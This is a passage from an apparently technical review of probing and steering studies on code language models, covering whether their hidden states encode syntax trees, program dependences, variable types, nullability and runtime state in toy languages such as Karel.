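| Detect a misspelled type | 50% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Detect a keyword replaced by a compatible one | 50% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Detect a replaced identifier | 50% | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| Detect two neighbouring tokens in the wrong order | 50% | 51.4% | 71.2% |
| Name the category of a keyword or symbol | 10% | 54.0% | 79.2% |
| Predict cyclomatic complexity | 10% | 34.6% | 39.5% |

With the spelling cue gone, the best score falls from 95.9% to 65.0%, only 3.5 points above BERT. Some of the drop may be due to the task itself, since changing `int` to `long` often leaves a valid program and no probe could then find anything wrong. Still, this leaves very little evidence that the models' summary vectors carry the meaning of types. (Probes aimed directly at the types of variables are a separate line of work, covered in the next section.)

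The task on token order is the closest of these to pure syntax. Changing `int foo = 4;` to `int = foo 4;` breaks the grammar but keeps every token. Only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored well above chance. The other six code models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them was CodeT5, from which AST-Probe recovered Python syntax trees with an F1 of 0.70.

These results are compatible because the two studies probed different vectors. AST-Probe used the hidden state of every token. INSPECT used one summary token for the whole method in most of its tasks, and a model may represent a local error at the affected tokens without copying it to the summary token. CodeBERT had an advantage here because its training included detecting tokens that another program had replaced. A low score in INSPECT is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

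In the keyword task, the probe had to generalise to new words. For example, it might train on `int` and `double` and then have to put `float` in the same category. Memorising a label for each token wouldn't help, so the 79% score shows that the models place related keywords near each other. But the scores were highest at the first layer, which suggests that this similarity comes mostly from the words themselves rather than the code around them.

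Karmakar and Robbes found that most code models beat BERT on only seven of the 15 tasks. Three of the eight code models did worse than BERT overall.

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) reached a more favourable view of code models using eight other tasks, some syntactic and some semantic. According to Karmakar and Robbes, the code models beat BERT on six of these tasks, and GraphCodeBERT did best at predicting data-flow edges, which resembles one of its training tasks. BERT did about as well as the code models on the other two, which concerned algorithms and readability.

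The datasets for the algorithm and readability tasks had only 934 and 200 examples, too few to detect a moderate difference, so these results don't show that training on code helps with syntax and variables but not with what a program does as a whole. One of the other tasks, whether a variable has been declared, was so unbalanced that always answering "yes" scored 90%. Karmakar and Robbes used balanced datasets, which may partly explain their lower scores.

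### Control flow, control dependence and data dependence

The semantic tasks above are a mixed group, and it isn't always clear which property each one tests. Ma and colleagues instead took three graphs that compilers and other program-analysis tools use, and asked whether a probe could recover their edges. Each graph links pairs of statements. In `total_length`:

- A control-flow graph links a statement to any statement that can run immediately after it. The loop header has an edge to `n += len(w)` and another to `return n`.
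- A control-dependence graph links a statement to the one that decides whether it runs. `n += len(w)` depends on the loop header, while `return n` does not, because it runs however many times the loop repeats.
- A data-dependence graph links a statement that uses a value to the statements that may have set it, as with `return n` and the two lines that assign `n`.

Their probe takes two pieces of code and combines the token vectors within each piece, using learned weights. A small nonlinear network then uses both results to predict whether an edge joins the two pieces. They used the same probe for syntax, with pairs of nodes from the same small subtree as the positive examples. The code was in Java, C and C++. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

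The four smaller models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, scored above 70% on syntactic pairs. In Ma and colleagues' plots, they scored very roughly 75–80% on control dependence, 60–70% on data dependence and 25–45% on control flow. CodeBERT scored above 60% on data dependence although its training included no data flow, so learning to fill in missing tokens seems to be enough to produce whatever this probe detects.

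Ma and colleagues conclude that code models are proficient at syntax and less consistent on semantics. I don't think the scores support that ranking, because each task has its own negative examples, and a task with easy negatives will get a higher score whatever the model represents. The order of the three semantic scores also suggests simpler explanations. Control dependence, which has the best score, is the relation that follows most directly from nesting in the syntax tree. Data dependence usually comes with a repeated variable name, so a probe could do fairly well by checking whether two statements both contain `n`, and this nonlinear probe has the capacity to learn that check. A control task with random labels, or negative pairs that share a variable name without a dependence, would help rule this out, but the study has neither.

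Control flow is the relation closest to execution, and Ma and colleagues connect its low score with language models' difficulty with tasks about running code. They may be right, but the score could also be low because the probe has to make a fine distinction. Statements that run in succession are mostly neighbours in the text, and the probe has to tell them from pairs that are nearly neighbours.

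They also tested whether each attention head gave significantly more attention to tokens related to a statement than to unrelated tokens. In CodeBERT, on Java, 129 of the 144 heads did so for control flow and only 65 for control dependence. Yet control flow was the hardest relation for the probe to recover, and control dependence the easiest. In StarCoder and Code Llama, two larger decoder models, no head gave significantly more attention to tokens related by control dependence, but the probe recovered that relation about as well as it did from the smaller models. The amount of attention a relation receives is therefore a poor guide to how well the hidden states encode it, which is a reason to be careful with Wan and colleagues' 67%.

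The newest models in this group of studies are StarCoder, Code Llama and the larger CodeT5+, all from 2023. Part of the earlier pattern held for them. Control dependence was again the easiest semantic relation to recover and control flow the hardest, and syntactic pairs were again easiest to recover from fairly early layers.

The results were very different for naming each token's role in the syntax. The smaller models mostly scored between 60% and 80%, while the larger ones stayed at about 30% or below. StarCoder writes grammatical code, so its low score probably doesn't mean that it has learned less grammar than CodeBERT.

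One possible cause of the poor results is that some labels depend on later tokens. In `if (a < c)`, the correct label for `a` is "binary expression", but a decoder that has read only `if (a` can't tell that a comparison follows. This can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5+ also did badly and its encoder reads the complete program. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger hidden states contain so much other information that the syntactic roles are harder to find. If so, the scores depend on how well this probe handles large vectors and can't be used to compare models of different sizes. None of these studies includes a model from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show whether the early pattern still holds.

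### Could token types explain the scores?

The most serious objection to this work is that a probe can seem to recover a tree when the model's hidden states mainly record something much cruder, such as whether each token is a keyword, a bracket or a variable name. In ordinary code, the kind of token already predicts much of the tree. For example, `for` and `in` are always siblings, two edges apart, and a closing bracket usually has the same parent as the last opening one. A distance probe could learn the typical tree distance for each pair of token kinds, and its predictions would correlate well with the true distances even if the model represented no individual tree. The correlation of 0.60 from CodeBERT's input embeddings suggests that a lot of the information is available in roughly this form.

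Wan and colleagues' measurements aren't well suited to ruling this out. Their attention test counts only siblings, which are two edges apart, the shortest possible distance between two leaves. Their correlation covers all distances but combines them in one number, so a probe could score high by separating siblings from all other pairs, even if it couldn't tell a distance of four from a distance of eight. The longer distances matter because without them a tree would be only a set of local groups.

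Ma and colleagues give an example in which token identity matters more than the syntax tree. In a function that returns the larger of `a` and `b`, the `a` and `b` in the condition `a > b` are two edges apart in the tree, while that `a` and the one in `return a` are four edges apart. But CodeBERT's vectors for the two occurrences of `a` are closer (a distance of 65.8) than its vectors for `a` and its sibling `b` (85.5). This is one function, and the distances come from the raw hidden states. A structural probe transforms the states first and could discard the part that encodes the name, so the example doesn't refute the probe's results. It does show that the tree doesn't mainly determine the distances between these vectors.

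A structural probe can also miss relations that the model encodes nonlinearly, because the probe is linear. A bad score at long distances therefore wouldn't mean that the information is absent, but it would count against the stronger claim that the hidden states are laid out like a syntax tree.

A direct test would keep the same two tokens and change the tree between them. For example, `a` and `b` are siblings in `a + b` but further apart in `f(a) + b`. If a probe can track such changes, and remains accurate when the results are split by tree distance, then token types can't explain its accuracy.

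The objection weakens the distance correlations much more than it weakens the AST-Probe results. A representation of token types alone should behave like the input embeddings, which gave an F1 of 0.36 in Python, compared with 0.75 for CodeBERT. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in the trees they built without any training on syntax, where CodeBERT scored 45 and its input embeddings scored 19. So the layers of a trained model add information about how the tokens in a particular program group together, and fairly simple methods can recover it.

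It is less clear how far up the tree this information extends, because F1 counts every node equally and most nodes cover only a few tokens. A probe could reach 0.75 by getting calls, arguments and short expressions right while often misplacing the boundaries of loops and conditional blocks. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado propose scoring the different parts of the tree separately, but their published figures don't include that breakdown.

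## Do the models represent the types of values?

When Karmakar and Robbes swapped `double` for `int` in Java methods, their probe could barely tell the altered methods from the originals. But it had to classify each method from a single summary vector. A more direct test is to choose one variable, determine its type, and check whether a probe can read that type from the hidden state where the model needs it.

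In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) ran this test on two decoders that can fill gaps in code, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, 24 layers) and CodeLlama (7 billion, 32 layers). They generated 90,000 programs and wrote each one in Java, in Python with type annotations, and in Python without them. Names and literal values are random and differ between the versions, so a probe can't match programs by their text.

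### One masked call, three tasks

One of their programs in untyped Python looks like this, with a question mark for the gap:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` fits, because `len(30328)` is an error. In the gap-filling format, the model reads the text on both sides of the gap before it predicts the missing piece, so it has already seen `(n)`. Gorgone and Carcassi took the hidden state at the last token before the prediction and trained a separate linear probe for each of three tasks:

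- Which function belongs in the gap? There are two candidates, so guessing scores 50%.
- What is the type of the argument `n`? The options are integer, float, Boolean, string and a list of each, so guessing scores 12.5%.
- What is the type of the result `y`? The options are the same eight.

The third task is meant to test a small inference, from the argument to the function that accepts it and then to what that function returns. (In this program both functions return integers, so the choice makes no difference to the answer.)

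Gorgone and Carcassi report selectivity, but they drew a fresh random label each time, whereas Hewitt and Liang kept one random label per word. Nothing can predict fresh random labels, so the control probe scores about chance and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance, at most 50 for the first task and 87.5 for the other two. Selectivity is therefore a poor measure of what the probe could memorise, although random names and values leave less to memorise.

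Each cell below gives CodeLlama's score and then SantaCoder's, for probes trained and tested on the same kind of program:

| Task | Ceiling | Untyped Python | Annotated Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which function | 50 | 12 / 4 | 47 / 43 | 50 / 47 |
| Argument type | 87.5 | 84 / 85 | 86 / 86 | 87 / 87 |
| Result type | 87.5 | 44 / 40 | 83 / 79 | 91 / 83 |

(The 91 is above the ceiling, so the control probe must have scored slightly below chance there.) All these scores come from layers near the middle of each network, 11 to 13 in SantaCoder and 13 to 18 in CodeLlama.

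In untyped Python, the probes identify the argument's type about 97% of the time but the right function only 54% to 62% of the time. So the hidden state contains the type of `n` but very little information about which function accepts that type.

The result-type scores, 40 and 44, correspond to accuracies of about 52% and 56%. These are far above chance, but they may not involve the inference that the task is meant to test. Suppose the hidden state encodes what each of the two functions returns and nothing about which one fits. If the two return types are independent and evenly spread over the eight options, they agree one time in eight, and picking one of them at random is correct with probability

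$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 56\%.$$

Neither model does meaningfully better than this. Gorgone and Carcassi don't say whether the return types are independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it fits how poorly the probes choose between the functions.

The much higher scores in Java don't show that the models infer types either, because the answer is in the text. The last line of the Java version of the example begins `int y = f_`, which gives the result type just before the gap. Choosing the function is also easier, since `int n` shares a type word with the header `f_b(int x)` but not with `f_a(String s)`. A model could solve both tasks by finding and matching words. Annotated Python has similar cues.

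Gorgone and Carcassi don't report how often the models themselves filled the gap correctly, so the models may choose the right function in untyped Python but encode the choice in a way that a linear probe can't read. This seems unlikely, since linear probes read the choice almost perfectly in the other two versions. Also, when the probes trained on untyped Python were tested on annotated Python, their scores rose from 12 to 29 for CodeLlama and from 4 to 25 for SantaCoder. These probes had apparently found a direction related to the choice, but the hidden states for untyped code carried little information along it.

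### Is the argument's type just the literal?

In the example, `n = 30328` appears one line above the call. Digits without a decimal point indicate an integer, quotation marks a string, and square brackets a list. A probe could therefore identify the type of `n` even if the model recorded only the kind of literal it had read and did not represent which operations an integer supports.

This would still require some computation. The probe reads the hidden state at a token after the whole program, so the layers must have carried the information there from the literal. If the program contains several values, the layers must also have selected the right one by linking the `n` in the call to the line that assigns `n`. That link is part of static semantics. But in a program with only one prominent literal, the model could skip this step and just record that a number appeared recently.

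The probes' errors are consistent with reading types from literals. In untyped Python, the probes often recover whether a value is a list more reliably than what the list contains, because a list can be recognized from its outer bracket without looking at its contents.

A better test would use variables whose type differs from that of the nearest literal. In `n = len("tree")`, the literal is a string but `n` is an integer, so a model has to know what `len` returns to identify the type of `n`. Gorgone and Carcassi's programs range from one-line functions to ones with loops and conditionals. Some may require this kind of inference, but the published scores don't separate them, so the 97% is good evidence that the models track what kind of value a variable received but weak evidence that they can infer types.

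### Probes that cross from Java to Python

Gorgone and Carcassi also trained each probe on one kind of program and tested it on another, with no further training. These are the scores for argument type:

| Trained on | Tested on | CodeLlama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untyped Python | Java | 47 | 73 |
| Java | Untyped Python | 73 | 64 |
| Annotated Python | Java | 61 | 48 |
| Java | Annotated Python | 77 | 68 |

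Every score is well above zero, so the directions that encode types in one language partly match those in the other. A probe that depended on the grammar of its training language shouldn't transfer this well, because Java and Python code look very different. The Java programs have class and method declarations that the Python ones lack, and a list of strings is `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java and `["a", "b"]` in Python.

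A Java probe's success in Python could depend on something else that the languages share. Digits and quotation marks look the same in both, and the Java example contains `int n = 666`, which includes both the type word and the literal. The probe might use only the literal, and would then work in Python just because literals look the same there. Ruling this out would require training the probe on Java programs in which only the declaration reveals the type.

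Transfer was more erratic for result types. CodeLlama's probe scored 91 on Java and 4 on untyped Python, as one would expect if the probe had learnt to detect the `int` at the start of the line.

### Names that contradict types

In a second set of programs, every name contradicts the type. An integer variable might be called `var_str`, and a function that returns a list might be called `f_bool`. Gorgone and Carcassi applied the probes they had trained on random names to these programs, without retraining them, and measured how much selectivity fell.

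The probe's score for argument type in untyped Python fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. It also fell in Java, where the declaration states the correct type, from 87 to 74 in CodeLlama and from 87 to 71 in SantaCoder. The largest drop was from 77 to 36, when CodeLlama's Java probe was tested on annotated Python.

These losses are informative because the probes were trained with random names, so they could not have learned a link between names and types. If `var_str` changes a probe's answer, the name must have altered the hidden state along the directions that the probe uses for types.

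Misleading names seem to add noise that blurs the finer distinctions between types, rather than simply replacing the type. The probes' errors cluster among similar types. SantaCoder's probe increasingly mistakes integers for floats, CodeLlama's mistakes floats for integers, and the probes confuse list types with one another, while strings stay fairly stable. If the probes followed the names, their errors should be spread evenly, because each misleading name was drawn evenly from the seven wrong types.

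Some of the loss might also come from the unfamiliarity of the altered programs rather than the meaning of the names. These programs are full of words such as `str` and `float` that are absent from ordinary untyped code, and the probes had not been trained on hidden states from programs like these. Names such as `var_apple` and `var_chair` would have been a useful control.

### Correcting mispredicted types

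None of these probes changes what a model does. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, intervened on the hidden states while models predicted type annotations in real code. In one of their examples, the model has to fill the gap in this function:

```python
def is_palindrome(s: ?):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The call to `lower` shows that the answer is `str`. Lucchetti and Guha collected Python and TypeScript programs for which a model predicted the right type, then edited each program until the model predicted a wrong one. They renamed variables, renamed types, deleted other annotations, or gave a built-in type a second name. None of these edits changes the correct answer. In one 70-line Python program, a model correctly predicted `dict` for an argument called `config`. When they changed the argument's name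 to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`.

One explanation is that the model had relied on the name all along. Lucchetti and Guha favour another, that the model has a sound way of predicting types which fails to switch on when the code looks strange. To test this, they computed a steering vector for each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D}\big(h_\ell(p^+) - h_\ell(p^-)\big)$$

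Here $p^+$ is an original program, $p^-$ is its edited version, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token before the type, and $D$ is a set of hundreds of such pairs. The researchers then added the vectors to five neighbouring layers while the model read edited programs not included in the average.

The pairs in $D$ cover many types, with a cap on how often each appears, so the average vector can't encode that the answer is `dict` in one program and `float` in another. If adding this same vector restores both answers, the information about which type is correct must come from the model's processing of the edited program, which means the model had that information but wasn't using it.

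Across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, steering corrected 50–60% of the errors in TypeScript when Lucchetti and Guha had used all the kinds of edit, and up to 80% when they had only renamed types. It worked best in layers a little past the middle. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

An earlier version of the study, by Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for two StarCoderBase models. Each cell below shows the percentage of errors that the steering vector corrected, followed by the percentage that a random vector corrected. Without a vector the figure is zero, because the test set contains only programs that the model got wrong.

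| Edit | Language | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | Python | 90 / 10 | 84 / 7 |
| | TypeScript | 75 / 11 | 69 / 7 |
| Remove annotations | Python | 48 / 20 | 49 / 11 |
| | TypeScript | 41 / 31 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename variables | Python | 24 / 17 | 20 / 11 |
| | TypeScript | 29 / 26 | 26 / 9 |
| All edits | Python | 36 / 16 | 50 / 10 |
| | TypeScript | 51 / 11 | 40 / 4 |

A random vector sometimes corrects the model's prediction, probably because many of the test programs are close to the point where the prediction changes. Lucchetti and Guha stopped editing each program as soon as the prediction became wrong.

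The results for renamed types are strong. For renamed variables, the steering vector corrects only 20–29% of the errors, and in the 1B model this is barely more than a random vector corrects. The renamed-variables row is the most important for deciding between the two explanations. Renaming `Point` to `Type0` leaves every variable name in place, so a model that infers types from variable names still has its best evidence, and steering may only need to offset the effect of the unfamiliar type name. Renaming the variables removes that evidence. If the model had a robust way to infer types from how the program uses each value, steering should restore the correct answer there too, but it usually doesn't.

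Their view is partly defensible because some of the "wrong" predictions were acceptable, such as `any`, or `dict` where the original had the more specific `Config`. In the 2025 version, steering was less effective for combinations of model, language and edit where more of the mispredictions still passed the type checker (correlation −0.69). If renaming a variable tends to produce vague predictions rather than incorrect ones, the low scores exaggerate the problem. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that their vector switches type prediction on but doesn't make the predicted type more precise.

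Memorization could also explain the successes. Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models had these files in their training data. A model may therefore have memorized the original annotation, failed to recall it when the text changed, and recalled it with the vector's help. Repeating the experiment on code written after the models were trained would test this explanation.

Vectors also transferred between languages. In the 1B model, a vector from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renamed types, compared with 90% for a vector from Python. For TypeScript errors, the Python vector corrected 77% and the TypeScript vector 75%. With all edits, the gap was larger (27% against 36% for Python errors, and 34% against 51% for TypeScript errors). In the 2025 version, transfer was nearly as good as steering within one language in all five models. The shared part could be a mechanism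 for predicting types, as Lucchetti and Guha argue, or a more general signal that the code has odd placeholder names. Their experiments show that the information about types is usable, but not that it is separate from syntax, because they don't check whether steering also affects the model's grammar.

### Values that may be None

Some facts about types are harder to read off from a literal. A variable is nullable if it may hold no value, which Python writes as `None`. Consider this function:

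```python
def first_long(words):
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > 5:
            return w
    return None

hit = first_long(names)
```

Here `hit` is either a string or `None`, so `hit.upper()` could crash unless the program checks `hit` first. Nothing on the last line shows that `hit` could be `None`. A model has to infer from the body of `first_long` that the function can return `None`, then apply that to `hit`.

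dmodel, a group that applies interpretability to program analysis, tested this ability with 15 programs, using models of several sizes and saved copies from different points in their training. The models first learned to handle nullable values within a small stretch of code, well enough to meet many of the Python type checker's requirements. Only later did they begin to follow nullability from one part of a program to another. When the group looked for an internal representation of nullability, it found that one develops as models get larger and train for longer. A probe could then mark, as the model read a program, which uses of a variable it represented as nullable.

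The comparison over training is more convincing than the one across model sizes. Two saved copies of one model have hidden states of the same size, so if a probe does better on the later copy, the improvement must come from what the model learned. A probe may score higher on a larger model only because it has more coordinates to work with. The order in which the abilities appear also suggests that models learn short-range cues first. Code that checks `if x is not None` usually has `None` written nearby, and a model can learn that association long before it can follow a value through a function call.

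### The same heads for Python, Java and Go

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for the components that attach types to variables. They studied three languages that declare types differently, with `x: int` in Python, `int x` in Java and `var x int` in Go. They searched LLaMa 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for attention heads in which a variable's name attends most strongly to that variable's type word. Each model had heads that did this for every example in all three languages.

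These heads pick out the right type word even when a program declares three variables. Word order differs between the languages, so the heads must rely on earlier layers that have already processed each language's syntax. North and colleagues describe the models as having language-specific parsing in the early layers and shared semantic components in the middle layers.

They then trained probes, with one hidden layer each, to read the variable's type from the hidden state at its name. Within a language, accuracy was 100%. Across languages, it was at least 85% in all but one case, a probe trained on Go that scored 72% on Java in Pythia. But all three languages use the word `int`, and their words for strings are nearly the same, so the heads may just be copying the type word. Copying the right word to the right variable is useful, but less impressive than inferring a type the program doesn't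 state.

Next they switched off the shared heads and tested the same probes again. Accuracy across languages fell to between 20% and 75%. Within each language, the results varied:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

In most cases, a Java or Go probe could still find the type in its own language. North and colleagues suggest that these probes fell back on features tied to the language's syntax. If so, the models represent the type in two ways, a shared one that depends on the heads and a language-specific one that remains without them. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a type can be represented apart from one language's syntax. However, North and colleagues didn't retrain the probes after the ablation, so some of the lost information may have moved rather than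 disappeared, as in Jiang's experiments. They also don't report the effect of removing the same number of other heads, or whether the ablation changes the code the models write.

Python suffered most, and North and colleagues speculate that the models translate every language into something like Python internally. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) points in another direction. When two Llama-based models translated between programming languages, their intermediate layers were closest to English, including the keywords that programming languages borrow from it. (The abstract of *Beyond Syntax* also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only variable types, and scope is on the list of future work.)

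### Language and names are different problems

Probes, steering vectors and attention heads for types all transfer between languages whose declarations look different, so models probably don't represent types only as part of one language's grammar. But types could still share directions with syntax that the languages have in common. Java and Python both have assignments, calls and loops, so a direction that mixed "integer" with "inside a call" could also transfer. None of these studies probed for statement types and value types in the same hidden states, then removed one to see whether the other could still be decoded.

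It is less clear how much the models rely on names. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes reached 97% with random names, so the models don't need a helpful name when a literal or a declaration supplies the type. But the type of a function argument often has to be inferred from how the code uses the value, as with `s.lower()`. For such arguments, Lucchetti and Guha found that losing the name could change the predicted type and that steering seldom restored the original prediction.

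*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests models' answers using 317 Python variables whose types follow from the surrounding code. Each variable appears with its original name, a neutral placeholder, and a name that suggests a different type. Probing the models' hidden states on the same programs would show where the name matters. If the probe's accuracy drops a lot with the placeholder, the name was supplying much of the type information. If it drops a lot only with the misleading name, the models work out the type from the code and the name interferes afterwards.

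## Do the models represent what a program does when it runs?

To test whether a model represents runtime values, such as the 4 and the 6 that `n` takes in `total_length`, researchers must know a program's state after every step. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) therefore trained a model from scratch on programs in a very small language.

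### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard used a version of Karel, a language Stanford uses to teach programming, without loops or conditionals. Programs control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. `move` advances the robot one space unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add and remove markers on its space. A program is a list of these five commands, and each command produces one new state.

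Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text shows the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program, but not the states in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token of these texts. To test it, they gave it five new pairs of input and output grids and had it write a program, which was correct if it turned every input grid into its output grid.

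For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct, and at one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands whatever the grids showed. Over the next quarter, which Jin and Rinard call syntax acquisition, its programs became much more varied and accuracy rose to 25%. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, accuracy rose to 92.4%. "Syntax" is a loose label, because they restricted the output to program tokens, which made every program grammatical from the start.

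Probes trained on the model's hidden states, averaged across layers as it wrote each command, predicted three facts about the robot after that command: the direction it faced, its position relative to its start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. By the end of the model's training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63% for a linear probe, 79% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82% for one with two. Over the second half of training, these scores rose almost linearly with the share of correct programs ($R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90).

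The model is unlikely to have simply recalled these states from training, because every training program had at least six commands, so no training text showed the result of running only the first few. The probe with one hidden layer still got the robot's position right 93% of the time after one command and 75% after five. Accuracy would decline steadily like this if the model executed the commands and its errors accumulated, but it could also decline because the robot can be in more places after five commands than after one. Accuracy on direction peaked after six commands, the shortest length for which training showed a result, and Jin and Rinard accept that the model also does some recall.

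### Swapping left and right

A more serious worry is that the probe, rather than the model, executes the program. The hidden states might hold only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might learn to follow those commands because it is trained on the true program states. Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't test this, because random states follow no rules that a probe could learn. Jin and Rinard instead changed the rules for how each command affects the program state.

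Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, and the model writes four commands:

| Command | State under the real meanings | State with left and right swapped |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north |
| `move` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north |

Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of the commands, recomputed the robot's states under the swapped meanings, and trained a new probe to predict them. The text and the model's hidden states stayed the same, and only the answers that the probe had to learn changed. If the hidden states hold only the grids and the commands, the new probe should do as well as the old one, since the swapped rules are no harder to follow. If they hold the robot's real position and direction, the new probe has to convert these into the position and direction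 under the swapped rules, and should lose some accuracy.

They also tried a harsher change that reassigned all five commands. In that version `turnRight` moves the robot forward and the other four commands turn it. These are the scores at the end of training:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
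| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The swap lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 points and the other probes' scores by about 2 points. Reassigning all the meanings lowered scores by 6 to 12 points. For the linear probe, the gap between scores on real and swapped meanings also grew as the model got better at writing programs.

These gaps are evidence against the idea that the hidden state records only the starting grids and the commands. The hidden state could still be recording the whole text, which also includes output grids produced by the commands' real meanings. In the example, the output grid shows the robot above and to the right of its start, which helps a probe trained to predict the real positions and misleads one trained to predict the swapped positions.

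In an appendix experiment, Jin and Rinard blanked out the output grids and gave the model the original programs. When the probes had to predict the state one command back, the drop in score caused by the swap shrank from 4.5 to 0.7 points for the linear probe, and from just under 2 points to 0.3 or less for the two nonlinear probes. The hidden states were still informative, since the nonlinear probes scored 80% and 82% on the real meanings. This is roughly what should happen if most of the original drop came from the output grids. The result isn't decisive, because the model had never seen blank outputs in training, and because a nonlinear probe may be able to mirror the robot's path while losing little accuracy when no obstacle is in the way.

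With the outputs blanked, the gap for the reassigned commands was still 5 to 15 points, but this comparison is less even. Under the real meanings, only two commands turn the robot, and the two marker commands don't affect anything the probe predicts. Under the reassigned meanings, four commands turn it, so the probe has to account for more commands even if it works from a plain record of the text. The linear probe's losses fit this explanation. With the outputs blanked, it lost 9 to 25 points on direction over the first five commands, and less than 5 on position.

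The hidden states clearly contain enough information to recover the robot's state, but it is less certain than the headline result suggests how much of the execution the model had already done. Whether the model uses this information is an open question, according to Rinard, who says in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

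### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did test for use, on an even simpler language. A shortened program looks like this:

```
a = 7
b = a
c = 3
d = b
#d:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `d`, which is 7. Finding it takes three steps, from `d` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to 7. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each has 16 assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that don't lead to the answer.

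The model learned in three phases, as did five more trained from different random starting points. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the digit on the first line. This shortcut often works because the long chains in these programs tend to start near the top. Much later, accuracy jumped again, to above 99.9%.

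To find out how the trained model gets its answers, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program twice, the second time with a different digit at the start of the chain (say 2 instead of 7). They copied one hidden state from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed to 2. If it did, that hidden state carried the value the model later used.

When the answer wasn't near the top of the program, the value moved along the chain. It appeared first at the 7, then a layer or two later at the `a` in `b = a`, then at the `b` in `d = b`, and near the last layer at the query. The signal was weaker in longer chains. One attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, so the model reuses some components instead of learning each step separately. The model also answered correctly on chains of up to 13 steps, far longer than any in training. This is strong evidence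 that it uses a general procedure that follows what the assignments mean.

The general procedure didn't replace the shortcut, though. When the answer is on the first line, the fully trained model still copies that digit directly to the final token within the first two layers. The shortcut works only for programs of about the length used in training. In programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on line 1 but stayed high when it was further down. A model can therefore learn a general procedure and still get easy cases wrong because it uses a shortcut it learned earlier.

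Wu and colleagues also found that, at the right-hand side of an assignment, the digit and the variable's name occupy different parts of the hidden state. They selected 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect on the answer 92% of the time, compared with 87% for swapping only the name directions. This is causal evidence that the model stores names and values separately, but it doesn't show the same for syntax and semantics. Wu and colleagues don't report whether swapping one left the other intact.

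A conventional probe would have missed most of this. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered the value of an assigned variable at most 31% of the time, and the complete set of values at most 9% of the time. The model probably keeps each value at the line that assigned it, so no single position holds them all. Wu and colleagues infer instead that the model tracks only the variables it needs. That can't be quite right, because the model reads from left to right and the query comes last. The hidden states on the first 16 lines are therefore identical whichever variable is queried, so they can't favour the relevant chain.

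### When can the model use its own answer?

The two models above saw nothing but toy programs. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied 16 pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. One kind updates two variables in a loop:

```python
def advance(k):
    p, q = 2, 6
    for i in range(k):
        p, q = q, p + 1
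    return p

result = advance(3)
# The value of result is "
```

The pair goes from (2, 6) to (6, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 4), so the answer is 7, a digit that doesn't occur in the program.

Chen and colleagues asked two questions about the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at every layer. The first is whether a linear probe can read the correct digit from it. If so, they call the answer available. The second is whether the model itself can turn that hidden state into the correct digit without looking back at the code. To find out, they copied the hidden state into a second prompt that contained only the last line, then let the remaining layers run. The bare prompt already favours some digits, especially 1, so they subtracted the scores it produces on its own:

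$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{patch}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

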